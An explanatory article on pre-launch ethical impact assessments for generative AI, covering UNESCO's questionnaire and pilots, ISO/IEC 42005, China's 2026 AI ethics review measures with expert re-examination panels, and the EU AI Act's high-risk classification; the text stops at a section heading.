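# Ethical impact assessments before the launch of high-risk generative AI: scope, expert review panels and mandatory approval

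## What is an ethical impact assessment, and what does one contain?

An ethical impact assessment is a structured written study of an AI system, done before the system goes into use. In it, the people responsible for the system explain whom it may harm or benefit, how, and what they will do about that. The method suits any kind of AI, but it has drawn more attention since late 2022, when companies began releasing generative AI applications to the general public. These applications, such as chatbots and image generators, run on models that produce text, images, sound, video or code.

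Some laws and proposals require more than a study. Under the full proposal, the developer of a high-risk application (one that a rule singles out for its use, reach or capability) writes an assessment, which experts from outside the company then review. These experts are chosen from a standing pool, in some versions by lot. The developer can't put the application on the market until a named body approves it.

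Assessment, review and approval are separate steps, and existing schemes usually include only one or two of them. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire from the UN's education, science and culture agency, covers only assessment. So does PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), which the Pan American Health Organization developed with the Inter-American Development Bank to help health organisations assess an AI project before they use it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adds review. It advises research projects seeking European Union funding, and has one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the ethics experts who check their work, but the review concerns a grant rather than a product launch. China's 2026 measures come closest to including all three steps, for a listed set of activities.

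The separation matters because people tend to cite evidence for one part to support another. Evidence that a questionnaire is good doesn't show that an outside panel will judge the answers well, and evidence for both doesn't show that a veto is worth the delay.

### The making of a generative application

Developers first decide what to build and for whom, then collect data. For a large text model, they gather and filter an enormous body of writing. They train the model to predict the next fragment of a passage, using software that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but this training does not teach it to follow any particular standards of behavior.

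During tuning, people write sample answers or rank the model's own, and further training makes the model more likely to give the answers they prefer. Other models now do part of this work. In product design, a team turns the model into a usable product by writing standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, adding filters, connecting a search engine or a company's files, and setting an age limit. After launch, an update can replace the model while the interface stays the same.

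*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides the same process into six stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring use, and provides questions and a documentation checklist for each. It emphasizes the first stage because decisions made there affect every later one. Its example, a Stanford model that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces, was not generative, but the point also applies to generative systems. Better data or a friendlier interface would not have fixed that project. Smith and colleagues think the researchers would probably have changed or dropped it if they had first read the social science on gender and sexuality.

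An assessment can change less as the work proceeds. Before data collection, it can still lead developers to stop the project, change the sources, or seek material in a neglected language. After training, removing a body of text requires another training run, which is very expensive for a leading model. The alternative is a patch in tuning, which may hide the effect without removing the cause. Instructions, filters and age limits remain easy to change until quite late. Just before launch, the realistic options are delay, a narrower release, or a warning label. An update reopens some of these choices, provided somebody repeats the assessment.

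Assessment is also harder when an application runs on another company's model, as many do. A firm that rents access to a model for its tutoring product may never see the training data, so even an honest and thorough assessment of the product can contain almost nothing about the underlying model.

### Where the idea comes from

The written study in an ethical impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the damage the agency cannot avoid and the alternatives to its plan, and the agency must make it public. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act prescribes only a process, so an agency may go ahead with a harmful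 project once it has properly described the damage.

Ethical impact assessment took the idea of reviewers with a veto from medicine. From 1966, the US Public Health Service required institutions that received its research funding to have a committee review studies on human subjects before they began. Congress wrote this requirement into law in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. A research ethics committee can demand changes to a study or prevent it from starting.

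Medical ethics review is an imperfect model for AI. Under US federal rules, review committees are supposed to weigh the risks to study participants but not the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An assessor of a chatbot with millions of users would mostly want to know about those effects. In Europe, the traditional procedure for research review does not specifically focus on fundamental rights, as Mantelero observes, so there has been an attempt to build a rights assessment into it.

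### UNESCO's questionnaire

UNESCO's form shows what an assessor has to write down. It puts into practice UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which lists ethical impact assessment first among its areas of policy action. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation. They implement it voluntarily (OECD, 2026).

The form's stated aims are to check whether a particular system agrees with the Recommendation's values and principles, and to promote transparency. UNESCO wants the public to have access to information about AI systems and how developers made them.

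An early UNESCO leaflet aimed the tool at AI developers. The 2023 version is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. UNESCO reasons that public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive areas of life. Because buyers often cannot know what data the seller used, officials fill in only what they know, such as the project's purpose and whether it needs AI at all. They send other questions to the bidders and can consider the answers when choosing a supplier. The team should start in the design phase, return to the form while drafting the contract, and revisit it at regular intervals once the system is running.

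The assessment has 11 sections. The first four establish whether the project makes sense and who is accountable for it, and the other seven address the Recommendation's principles one by one.

| Section | A sample of what it asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Project description | Does the system use an off-the-shelf model such as ChatGPT? |
| 2. Proportionality and do no harm | Did the team consider options without an algorithm? Could others adapt the system for mass surveillance? |
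| 3. Project governance | Who has the final say within the team? |
| 4. Multistakeholder governance | Which affected people have the least power over the tool's development? |
| 5. Safety and security | If someone corrupted the training data, how would the team know? |
| 6. Fairness, non-discrimination, diversity | Did accuracy differ between groups of people? |
| 7. Sustainability | Has the team measured the system's power consumption? |
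| 8. Privacy and data protection | Can users request the deletion of their data? |
| 9. Human oversight | Which people can override the system's decisions? |
| 10. Transparency and accountability | Do users know that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| 11. Awareness and literacy | Can the public find information about the system online? |

For each principle, the team also fills in one table for good effects and one for bad. One of UNESCO's examples of a bad effect is a chatbot using abusive language towards some users. The team rates the gravity of such a harm as moderate or minor, serious, critical, or catastrophic. "Serious" means a temporary loss of things like dignity or autonomy, "critical" means an enduring loss, and "catastrophic" includes death and irreversible injury. The team then lists who would suffer, directly and indirectly, and over what period, and rates how hard the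 harm would be to repair and how likely it is. Finally, it must explain how far the existing safeguards help, what it will add to them, and which extreme cases would warrant switching the system off immediately.

UNESCO adapted this scoring from human rights impact assessment, in particular from the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It gives no formula for combining the ratings and no total at which a system fails. The closest it comes to a pass-or-fail test is at the start, where a team should establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit its project. Everything after that depends on the team's own judgement, which UNESCO describes as "arbitrary" when it comes to severity. The design is reasonable as a prompt for reflection, but it would give an official little basis for approving or refusing a launch.

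The form also leaves it to the team to think of the harms. Smith and colleagues supply a list that could help:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping a group;
- allocative harms, when a system withholds opportunities or money from some people;
- quality-of-service harms, when it simply works worse for them;
- interpersonal harms, including harassment and breaches of privacy;
- societal harms, from misinformation to environmental damage.

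Approaches differ on whose ethics should be used to judge a system. UNESCO measures a system against a text that governments agreed on. Smith and colleagues assume that people hold different and equally valid values, and they offer tools for making and defending a choice rather than saying what is right or wrong. Their approach works for a team reflecting on its own ethics, but it would not work for a panel with the power to refuse approval, because a rejected developer is entitled to know which standard the product failed. The lack of a clear standard is most evident for content values, the moral, social or political standards that a model's answers have to meet. UNESCO's form has whole sections on fairness and transparency but none on content values, which appear only in scattered examples, such as false information or a chatbot whose phrasing implies that it has feelings.

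UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish the completed form but cannot require it, so transparency depends on their goodwill, and their record is mixed. *AI in Public Sector* (2026), by the UNESCO CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, found significant gaps in how public institutions carry out their existing transparency commitments when they deploy AI. The network proposes a template for disclosing information about such systems.

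### The pilots so far

UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public-innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, have tried the form in Latin America. The project launched in 2024, according to *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study from Apolitical, an online network for public servants. Bogotá's city government assessed its virtual assistant, Chatico. According to *Chatico*, a catalogue entry from the AI research centre IRCAI, the assistant guides residents through procedures in education, transport, public health and welfare. In Peru, five public bodies applied the form to systems in fields including agriculture and energy regulation. Excelsis, a private firm in Paraguay, tried it on a generative chatbot that it uses for company data.

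Teams told the organisers that the exercise started conversations their institutions had not been having, and several called it transformative. In Bogotá, it also raised questions about how the city managed citizens' data and whether the chatbot's governance was sufficient. The trial in Paraguay exposed gaps between the form and the country's rules.

This is thin evidence for a pre-launch requirement. Teams typically spent one or two sessions of about half a day on a form with well over a hundred questions, which is hardly enough time for an investigation, though it allows a good discussion. The Bogotá and Paraguay chatbots appear to have been in use already. Apolitical concedes that the published record does not detail what changes followed, so other evidence is needed to establish whether assessments alter launches. The clearest effect was on the form itself. Participants wanted an interactive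 online version, plainer language, modules that teams can select as needed, and more environmental and social indicators, and UNESCO is using those requests in a revision.

UNESCO (2025) reported that a larger project, supported by the European Commission, is piloting the assessment in 18 countries, along with a separate survey of how ready a government's laws and institutions are for AI. Over 70 countries are carrying out the readiness survey, so governments have so far been quicker to examine their general preparedness than particular AI systems.

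### The ISO standard

Companies that prefer an industry document can use ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on AI system impact assessment. It covers when to carry out an assessment, how to fit it into existing management processes, and what to document about effects on individuals, groups and society. The organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses and signs off the assessment internally. Companies cannot be certified against this standard because it contains guidance rather than requirements. They can be certified against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which covers managing AI across an organisation and requires a process for assessing impacts.

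### Test, audit, certification and licence

Suppose a company wants to launch a homework chatbot for twelve-year-olds. Its ethical impact assessment is the document in which it works out, before launch, which children the chatbot might harm, perhaps those who write in a second language or confide in it late at night, and what it will change to protect them.

A safety test measures how a system behaves. For example, engineers might send a chatbot 2,000 messages about self-harm and count the dangerous replies. An audit checks a claim against evidence. If a company says that it deletes children's conversations after 30 days, an outside firm inspects the database to see whether it does. In certification, an accredited body confirms that the company manages AI in the way ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The certificate may impress a school, but the company can sell without it. A licence is legal permission.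 If the law bars chatbots from classrooms until the education ministry approves them, even a company with good paperwork breaks the law by launching without that approval.

In practice these overlap. In its form, UNESCO asks whether the team tested the system before use, who audits it, whether the auditors have conflicts of interest, and whether anyone has done separate privacy and environmental assessments. An assessment therefore relies partly on other people's findings, and weak tests weaken it. Its own contribution is to identify, before testing, which harms deserve a test and who might suffer them. A licence need not involve an ethical assessment, since the ministry could approve the homework chatbot on its test scores alone.

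## How does China's 2026 ethics review of AI work?

Ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued China's 2026 measures. Their full title translates roughly as the Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (Trial). They are dated 20 March, and the ministry announced them on 3 April, according to *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. The measures are ministerial rules, not a statute, and took effect on the day of issue. *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, reprints the Chinese text.

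The 2026 measures build on broader measures from 2023, which cover ethics review across the sciences, including animal experiments and brain implants. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation of the 2023 measures by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 2023 measures still apply wherever the 2026 ones have no rule. They also contain most of the rules for the expert panel, so the 2026 measures are hard to understand without them.

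*加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explainer by the science and technology department of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部科技司), gives the official reasons for the review. Ethical risks such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes have become more prominent, and the Communist Party's leadership called for stronger ethics governance in 2022 and 2024.

### From application to decision

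The measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. If a private company in Hangzhou wanted to develop a companion chatbot for adults who live alone, the project would plausibly qualify because lonely users may come to depend on the chatbot.

The project leader applies to the company's own AI ethics committee. If the company has no committee, or its committee isn't able to do the review, a service centre does it instead. Provincial or national authorities set up these centres at existing institutions, and each centre can review projects for many organisations.

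The application consists of a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the staff, the funding, how the algorithms work, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and who is likely to use the product. The risk assessment amounts to an ethical impact assessment, in which the project leader describes the potential harms of the expected use, how the company will watch for them and what it will do in an emergency. The measures include no questionnaire like UNESCO's, so applicants have more freedom over what to discuss.

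The committee then carries out the preliminary review. It must have at least seven members, some of them from other organisations, and at least five must attend the meeting. Those present must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee can invite outside advisers with no direct interest in the project, but they can't vote. Under the 2023 measures, two-thirds of the members present must support any decision.

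Article 15 of the 2026 measures lists six matters for the committee to examine:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the criteria for choosing training data are reasonable, and whether the developer has taken steps against bias, discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithms.
- **Controllability:** whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can intervene in its basic operation.
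- **Transparency:** whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective techniques to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace a problem, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the developer adequately protects private data at every step from collection to use.

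The criteria cover training-data fairness and transparency but have no specific entry for content values, which China deals with mainly through a separate safety standard for generative AI. The criteria also rely on words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" and, like UNESCO's form, set no thresholds, even though the committee can refuse a project.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it, or require changes and another review. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the last option as approval after modification, but the Chinese text requires the committee to review the revised project again.

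If the committee requires changes or refuses approval, it must suggest revisions or give reasons. The company then has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must make a new decision within seven working days if it finds the appeal well founded. The 2026 measures provide no appeal to a higher body.

The committee generally has to review an approved project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. Between reviews, the project leader must report any change in the ethical risks.

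Two members can decide a case without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the company is making a small change to an approved plan without worsening the balance of risk and benefit. They can also handle a follow-up review when little has changed. If their decision is negative, or they have doubts or disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. This shorter process keeps minor updates from taking up full meetings, but it also gives companies a reason to describe a new version of a model as a minor update.

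### Expert re-examination

For most projects, the process ends with the company's committee or a service centre. A project on a special list also needs expert re-examination, which some translations call "reconsideration". The list covers the development of:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
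- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

These entries also appear on the 2023 list, alongside four from biology and medicine. Neither set of measures defines "human–machine integration". The 2023 list separately covers clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces, so the phrase probably includes more than implants. It is unclear whether the phrase includes a companion chatbot on a phone. Such a chatbot might fall under the entry on public opinion if it discusses current affairs with millions of people.

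Under the 2023 measures, the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. This is a weak point in the design, because a committee that reads the list narrowly can keep a project away from outside reviewers.

If the Hangzhou company's chatbot is on the list, the company must pass the preliminary review. It then applies to the department that Zhejiang's provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics. Enterprises owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry instead.

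The department assembles a panel of at least five people, including respected specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that carried out the preliminary review can't take part. Panel members must declare any direct interest in the case and follow the recusal rules.

The panel reviews the committee's preliminary opinion rather than assessing the chatbot afresh. It examines whether the opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements, and whether the committee assessed the risks and safeguards adequately. Under the 2023 measures, the panel must also consider the needs of technological development and China's actual circumstances, which gives it grounds for leniency towards a commercially important project.

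The department has 30 days from receiving the application to send back the panel's opinion. Together with the preliminary review, this makes 60 calendar days. A real case could easily take longer, because the first 30 days begin only when the committee accepts the application, and the committee has no deadline for its final decision after receiving the panel's opinion. Once a listed project is under way, follow-up reviews generally take place at least every six months. A major change in the ethical risks requires a new review and another application to a panel.

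A faster procedure applies in public emergencies, such as an epidemic. The whole review should generally take no more than 72 hours, including no more than 36 for the stage before the panel. The 2023 measures count the panel's work towards the 72 hours, so a panel might have only 36 hours. They also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### The panel's independence and power

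Officials form the panel, so a developer can't choose its own judges. But the national measures do not mention a random draw, so a provincial department could choose experts who are likely to favour a local company, and provinces compete to attract AI firms. A province could introduce a draw, since the 2026 measures allow local authorities to write their own detailed rules. The department can also have a service centre run the re-examination.

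The expert panel's voting rule can leave a case unresolved. The panel can only approve or disapprove, and either opinion needs two-thirds of all its members. A panel of five needs four votes, so a three-to-two split produces no opinion, and neither does a four-to-three split on a panel of seven. The measures contain no rule for what happens next. Unlike a committee, the panel cannot compromise by asking for changes.

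If the expert panel is deadlocked, the developer would probably have to wait, because the 2023 measures make it an offence to carry out a listed activity without passing both the ethics review and the re-examination. A department could ask the experts to talk again or add two more to the panel. Without a written rule, provinces may handle the same vote differently.

The panel also gives only an opinion, on which the company's committee or the service centre must base the final decision. In practice, the committee has little freedom to overrule a rejection, because the company would break the rules by proceeding. The arrangement has more effect on who is responsible, since the company's committee, rather than the state panel, formally approves the project and must keep reviewing it.

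Penalties come from other legislation, such as the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The 2023 measures list the conduct that can lead to punishment, including forging documents, working without approval and going beyond the approved scope. Committee members are also liable for falsifying materials, favouritism or neglect of duty. Neither set of measures has its own scale of fines.

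### A review of development rather than launch

The 2026 measures apply to research, technology development and similar activities, and each entry on the special list concerns the development of a system. The Hangzhou company therefore needs approval before it starts work on its chatbot. No rule requires it to return to the committee just before it releases the chatbot.

Early review takes place while a project is still easy to change, but many harms of a generative application are hard to see before the model exists. A committee can read a plan for preventing emotional dependence, but it can't yet test how the chatbot responds to a lonely user. A follow-up review may happen to fall shortly before the launch or months after it.

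It is also unclear whether the measures cover companies that use somebody else's finished model. A bank that adds a rented chatbot to its website, for example, may do too little development to be clearly covered. Some local rules go further, such as a guideline from Chongqing's science and technology bureau (重庆市科学技术局, 2024) that extended ethics review to supplying and using AI as well as developing it.

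### Could filing replace the panel?

Article 26 of the 2026 measures could exempt many public chatbots from expert re-examination. The exemption applies to AI activities that the state already regulates through registration, filing or administrative approval, if compliance with ethical requirements is part of that regulation. The article lists the management of generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating realistic text, images, sound or video.

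The 2023 measures already had an exemption, but it named only administrative approval as an example. Adding registration and filing makes the exemption much more relevant to generative AI, because services offered to the public usually go through filing before launch.

Algorithm filing overlaps considerably with the special list. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that filing applies to services with "public-opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The list uses very similar language for the systems that need a panel, so a developer of a popular chatbot could face both procedures unless Article 26 applies.

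Whether filing a generative AI service satisfies Article 26 is unsettled. There is a reasonable case that it does, because the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis already require providers to maintain an internal system for ethics review, so ethics is arguably part of what the authorities regulate. But an official can confirm that a company has an ethics procedure without examining the ethics of a particular product. If the exemption is meant to avoid duplicate checks, that check would be a poor substitute for a panel's review.

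The ministry's explainer presents the exemption in Article 26 as a way to reduce the burden on companies, but it doesn't identify any filing procedure that qualifies. Geopolitechs reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although the 2026 measures don't require this. The measures also don't specify who decides whether the exemption applies.

The answer determines how much outside review the measures add for generative AI. If filing counts, an ethics panel may never review the best-known chatbots, and the developer's own committee or a service centre will do the main ethics review. If it doesn't, developers will need a panel's approval to develop these chatbots and a completed filing to launch them.

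### Changes from the draft

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft that the ministry published for comment in August 2025. The final measures keep the basic procedure and the special list almost unchanged but differ from the draft in several details.

| Matter | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
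| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten |
| Duty to set up a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | As in 2023: AI organisations whose research touches ethically sensitive areas |
| Risks to assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Data in the application | Types, sources, collection and cleaning | Sources and collection |
| Privacy | Not a separate review criterion | One of the six criteria |
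| Intellectual property | Respect for it is a guiding principle | No longer among the principles |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | An explicit ban |
| Detailed local rules | Compulsory | Optional |

The ban for service centres is a clear improvement, because under the draft a centre could have approved a project for a fee-paying company and then re-examined its own decision.

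The narrower risk assessment is a step back, especially for generative AI. Deepfakes, one of the ministry's reasons for acting, often come from misusing tools intended for harmless purposes. For example, a voice generator for audiobooks can also imitate somebody's daughter in a call asking for money. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant who leaves it out has arguably submitted everything the final text requires. The shorter description of the data similarly lets an applicant leave out how it filters its data, which can remove whole groups of people.

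### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026, the ministry announced a trial of the system. It covers provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The official reasons included algorithmic discrimination and users' emotional dependence on AI.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, provides the fullest English account in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities for a pilot from 1 June to 30 November. The cities had to try out ethics reviews on real AI projects, develop committees and service centres, and help turn good practice into technical standards. Provincial authorities were to write procedures for expert re-examination and conduct at least three re-examinations during the pilot. The ministry planned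 to use the results to update the special list and create a database of ethical risk cases.

Three re-examinations are enough to find practical problems, such as missing documents or experts with conflicts of interest, but too few to show how often panels catch something that a company's committee missed. Cities also write their own summary reports, and the ministry has promised recognition, favourable policies and funding to regions that perform well. This may bias the results, because a city has more to gain from reporting a smooth procedure than from reporting that a panel couldn't agree.

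On 26 August, the ministry told a press conference that it was organising reviews in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, Beijing News). The report gives no number of completed reviews and mentions no refusals or penalties, so it is too early to credit the measures with stopping or changing any particular product.

The government may have better figures before the public does. Organisations must register approved projects from the special list on a national platform within 30 days. By 31 March each year, they must also report on their committees' work and the progress of the listed projects. Neither set of measures requires anyone to publish individual decisions. Even the official record could understate how often reviewers refuse projects, because the registration rule covers approved ones.

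### Criticism and the official case

The newsletter Geopolitechs calls the process "quasi-administrative approval" and compares its continuing checks with the regulation of medicines. That comparison fits listed projects fairly well but exaggerates the control over other projects, which can go ahead with only the approval of a committee funded by the company. The newsletter also considers China's criteria similar to Western ones on paper, but with more emphasis in practice on control and risk prevention.

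CSET's introduction to the draft gives a more political interpretation, describing the review as a check that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The text gives this interpretation some support, although the six criteria contain no explicit political test. "Public order" is among the interests that bring a project under the measures, and a system's power to influence opinion is enough to put it on the special list. An official panel could use those provisions against a chatbot that spreads medical falsehoods or one that helps people organise a protest.

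Criticism within China has focused more on competence. Liu Junrong, a medical ethics scholar at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that institutions' ethics committees vary widely in ability. Liu wants committees to bring in independent advisers when they lack expertise, and warns that researchers must follow the approved plan in substance as well as in form. Liu was speaking about medicine, where such committees have existed for years. A technology company that has just set one up will probably find the work harder.

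The ministry accepts that companies lack tools, standards and technical methods for managing ethical risks, so the "services" half of the measures provides for training, testing, advice and extra support for small firms. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's (2026) *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, regards the measures as an important refinement of China's ethics system.

AI may do some of the reviewing. In July 2026, developers launched version 2.0 of Yijian, a system of AI agents for ethics review, at a conference in Shanghai. The new version also reviews AI projects, with a focus on medical uses, according to 央视新闻's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster. Such a system could help an inexperienced committee notice a missing safeguard. It would do less to make the committee independent, because the company still provides the committee's staff, offices and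 budget.

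## Which generative AI applications should need an assessment?

Lawmakers have four main ways to define which applications need an ethical impact assessment. They can list uses, such as marking exams, or effects, such as swaying public opinion. They can give developers a questionnaire and require a full assessment above a certain score. Or they can set a threshold for the underlying model, based on the computing power used to train it or on what it can do in tests.

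China's 2026 measures require expert panel review of projects based on their effects, while the European Union relies mainly on a detailed list of uses in its AI Act.

### The EU's list of uses

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already falls under EU safety law and must be checked by a third party, as many medical devices must. The second, which matters more for generative AI, is when the system is intended for a use listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

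According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk. In education, these uses include deciding admissions and evaluating what students have learned. A chatbot that marks essays is therefore high-risk, but one that helps students write a school play is not.

The test is the system's intended purpose, as the provider (the Act's term for the developer) describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a person approve every output makes no difference, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

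A list of uses works well when the harm comes from a decision about an identifiable person, such as refusing a loan or visa, but badly when nobody intends the harm. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* points out that the draft leaves out general recommender systems, which may influence political opinions because political content is among the things they recommend. A video feed designed only to keep people watching could therefore shift more votes than a campaign tool without needing an assessment.

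Systems on the list can also escape through Article 6(3), which contains four exceptions. A provider can claim one if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- improves finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions in it;
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews the case;
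- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For other systems, a small difference in function can decide whether an exception applies. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't.

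Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, though they must document their reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The easiest way to avoid the rules is therefore to understate what a system does. The European Commission tries to limit this by judging connected systems as a whole, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking modules. But an authority has to notice a system before it can challenge the provider's description.

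### Who assesses what in the EU, and when

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect six days before the original deadline.

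Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption gives developers some reason to launch early and then claim that no later change is significant.

Before launch, the provider of a high-risk system must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does this itself and signs a declaration. Biometric systems, the eighth area, may need an outside certifier, but their providers can do the check themselves if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards, once these exist. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product.

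The Act's closest equivalent to an ethical impact assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must carry it out, not the developer. The duty applies to public bodies and private firms that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone using AI to score people's creditworthiness or set the price of life or health insurance.

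A city council that uses a chatbot to evaluate benefit claims would have to carry out an assessment, and so would a bank that uses AI to score borrowers. A private furniture maker that uses AI to reject job applicants would not, although its system is just as high-risk.

The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, the specific harms they may suffer, who will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It can refer to its data protection assessment to avoid repetition. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must supply a template. The deployer then sends the results to a national authority, but it doesn't have to wait for approval or ask outside experts to review them.

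### One model, thousands of uses

If a list of uses determines which applications need an assessment, developers have to know what their product is for. A general assistant can both draft a eulogy and rank job applicants, and its developer may learn about many uses only from customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk.

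Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. It does if the provider advertises it for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter ranking CVs with it. In *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the law firm William Fry warns makers of workplace assistants that contractual exclusions won't protect them without practical measures to support those exclusions.

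This reading is sensible, but it leaves developers with an awkward choice between preparing for high-risk uses they never planned and writing thorough exclusions that some customers will ignore. A customer who repurposes the assistant for hiring legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties without having seen the training data.

The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one by assisting with documents and technical access. The developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may do this. The same exclusion can also exempt the developer from the high-risk rules, which the customer must still follow. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide how far such exclusions protect developers.

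In *ExploreGen* (2024), Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help developers predict the uses of one technology, facial recognition. They prompted the model to suggest uses across 46 areas of life and to give the area, purpose, technical capability, operator and people affected for each use. In a second prompt, they gave the model the text of the AI Act and told it to act as a judge and classify each use.

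GPT-4 produced 138 uses and classified 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. It marked eight of the 138 as unrealistic, including a proposal to track people's carbon footprints by their faces. Its list covered all but three of the 75 uses that the researchers separately found in 97 articles. It also contained 16 uses that didn't appear in any of the three million papers the team searched.

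Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts then evaluated the results. Three compliance experts rated each use, and the majority label matched the model's in 94.5% of cases. That figure probably overstates their agreement with the model, because the experts saw its answer and reasoning before giving their own. They agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some thought that identifying suspects in recorded video should be illegal, while another considered it low risk.

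The study therefore supports using a model to find uses more than it supports letting the model classify them. It may also understate the difficulty, since facial recognition has far fewer uses than a general text model. Herdel and colleagues accept that a complete list is practically impossible even for their narrower case. Still, a long, imperfect list would improve on current practice. They cite research on some 32,000 documentation pages for AI models, in which developers filled in the sections on intended uses and risks only about 17–23% of the time.

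### Lists of effects

A list of effects applies regardless of the developer's intent. The video feed that the EU's list doesn't cover would plausibly fall under China's, which includes systems able to influence public opinion, whatever their purpose.

It is hard to decide which applications need an assessment from a list of effects, because nobody can measure most effects before launch. Almost any popular chatbot has some influence on opinion, and if the rule uses a word such as "significant", a developer can easily argue that its own product's influence is too small to count. A list also misses harms that its drafters didn't think of.

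Better drafting can reduce the vagueness. In 2026 the European Union banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An official can test whether a system produces such images by typing requests into it. Lawmakers could use the same wording to decide who must write an impact assessment, although the EU provision itself is a ban and does not require one.

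### Scores from a questionnaire

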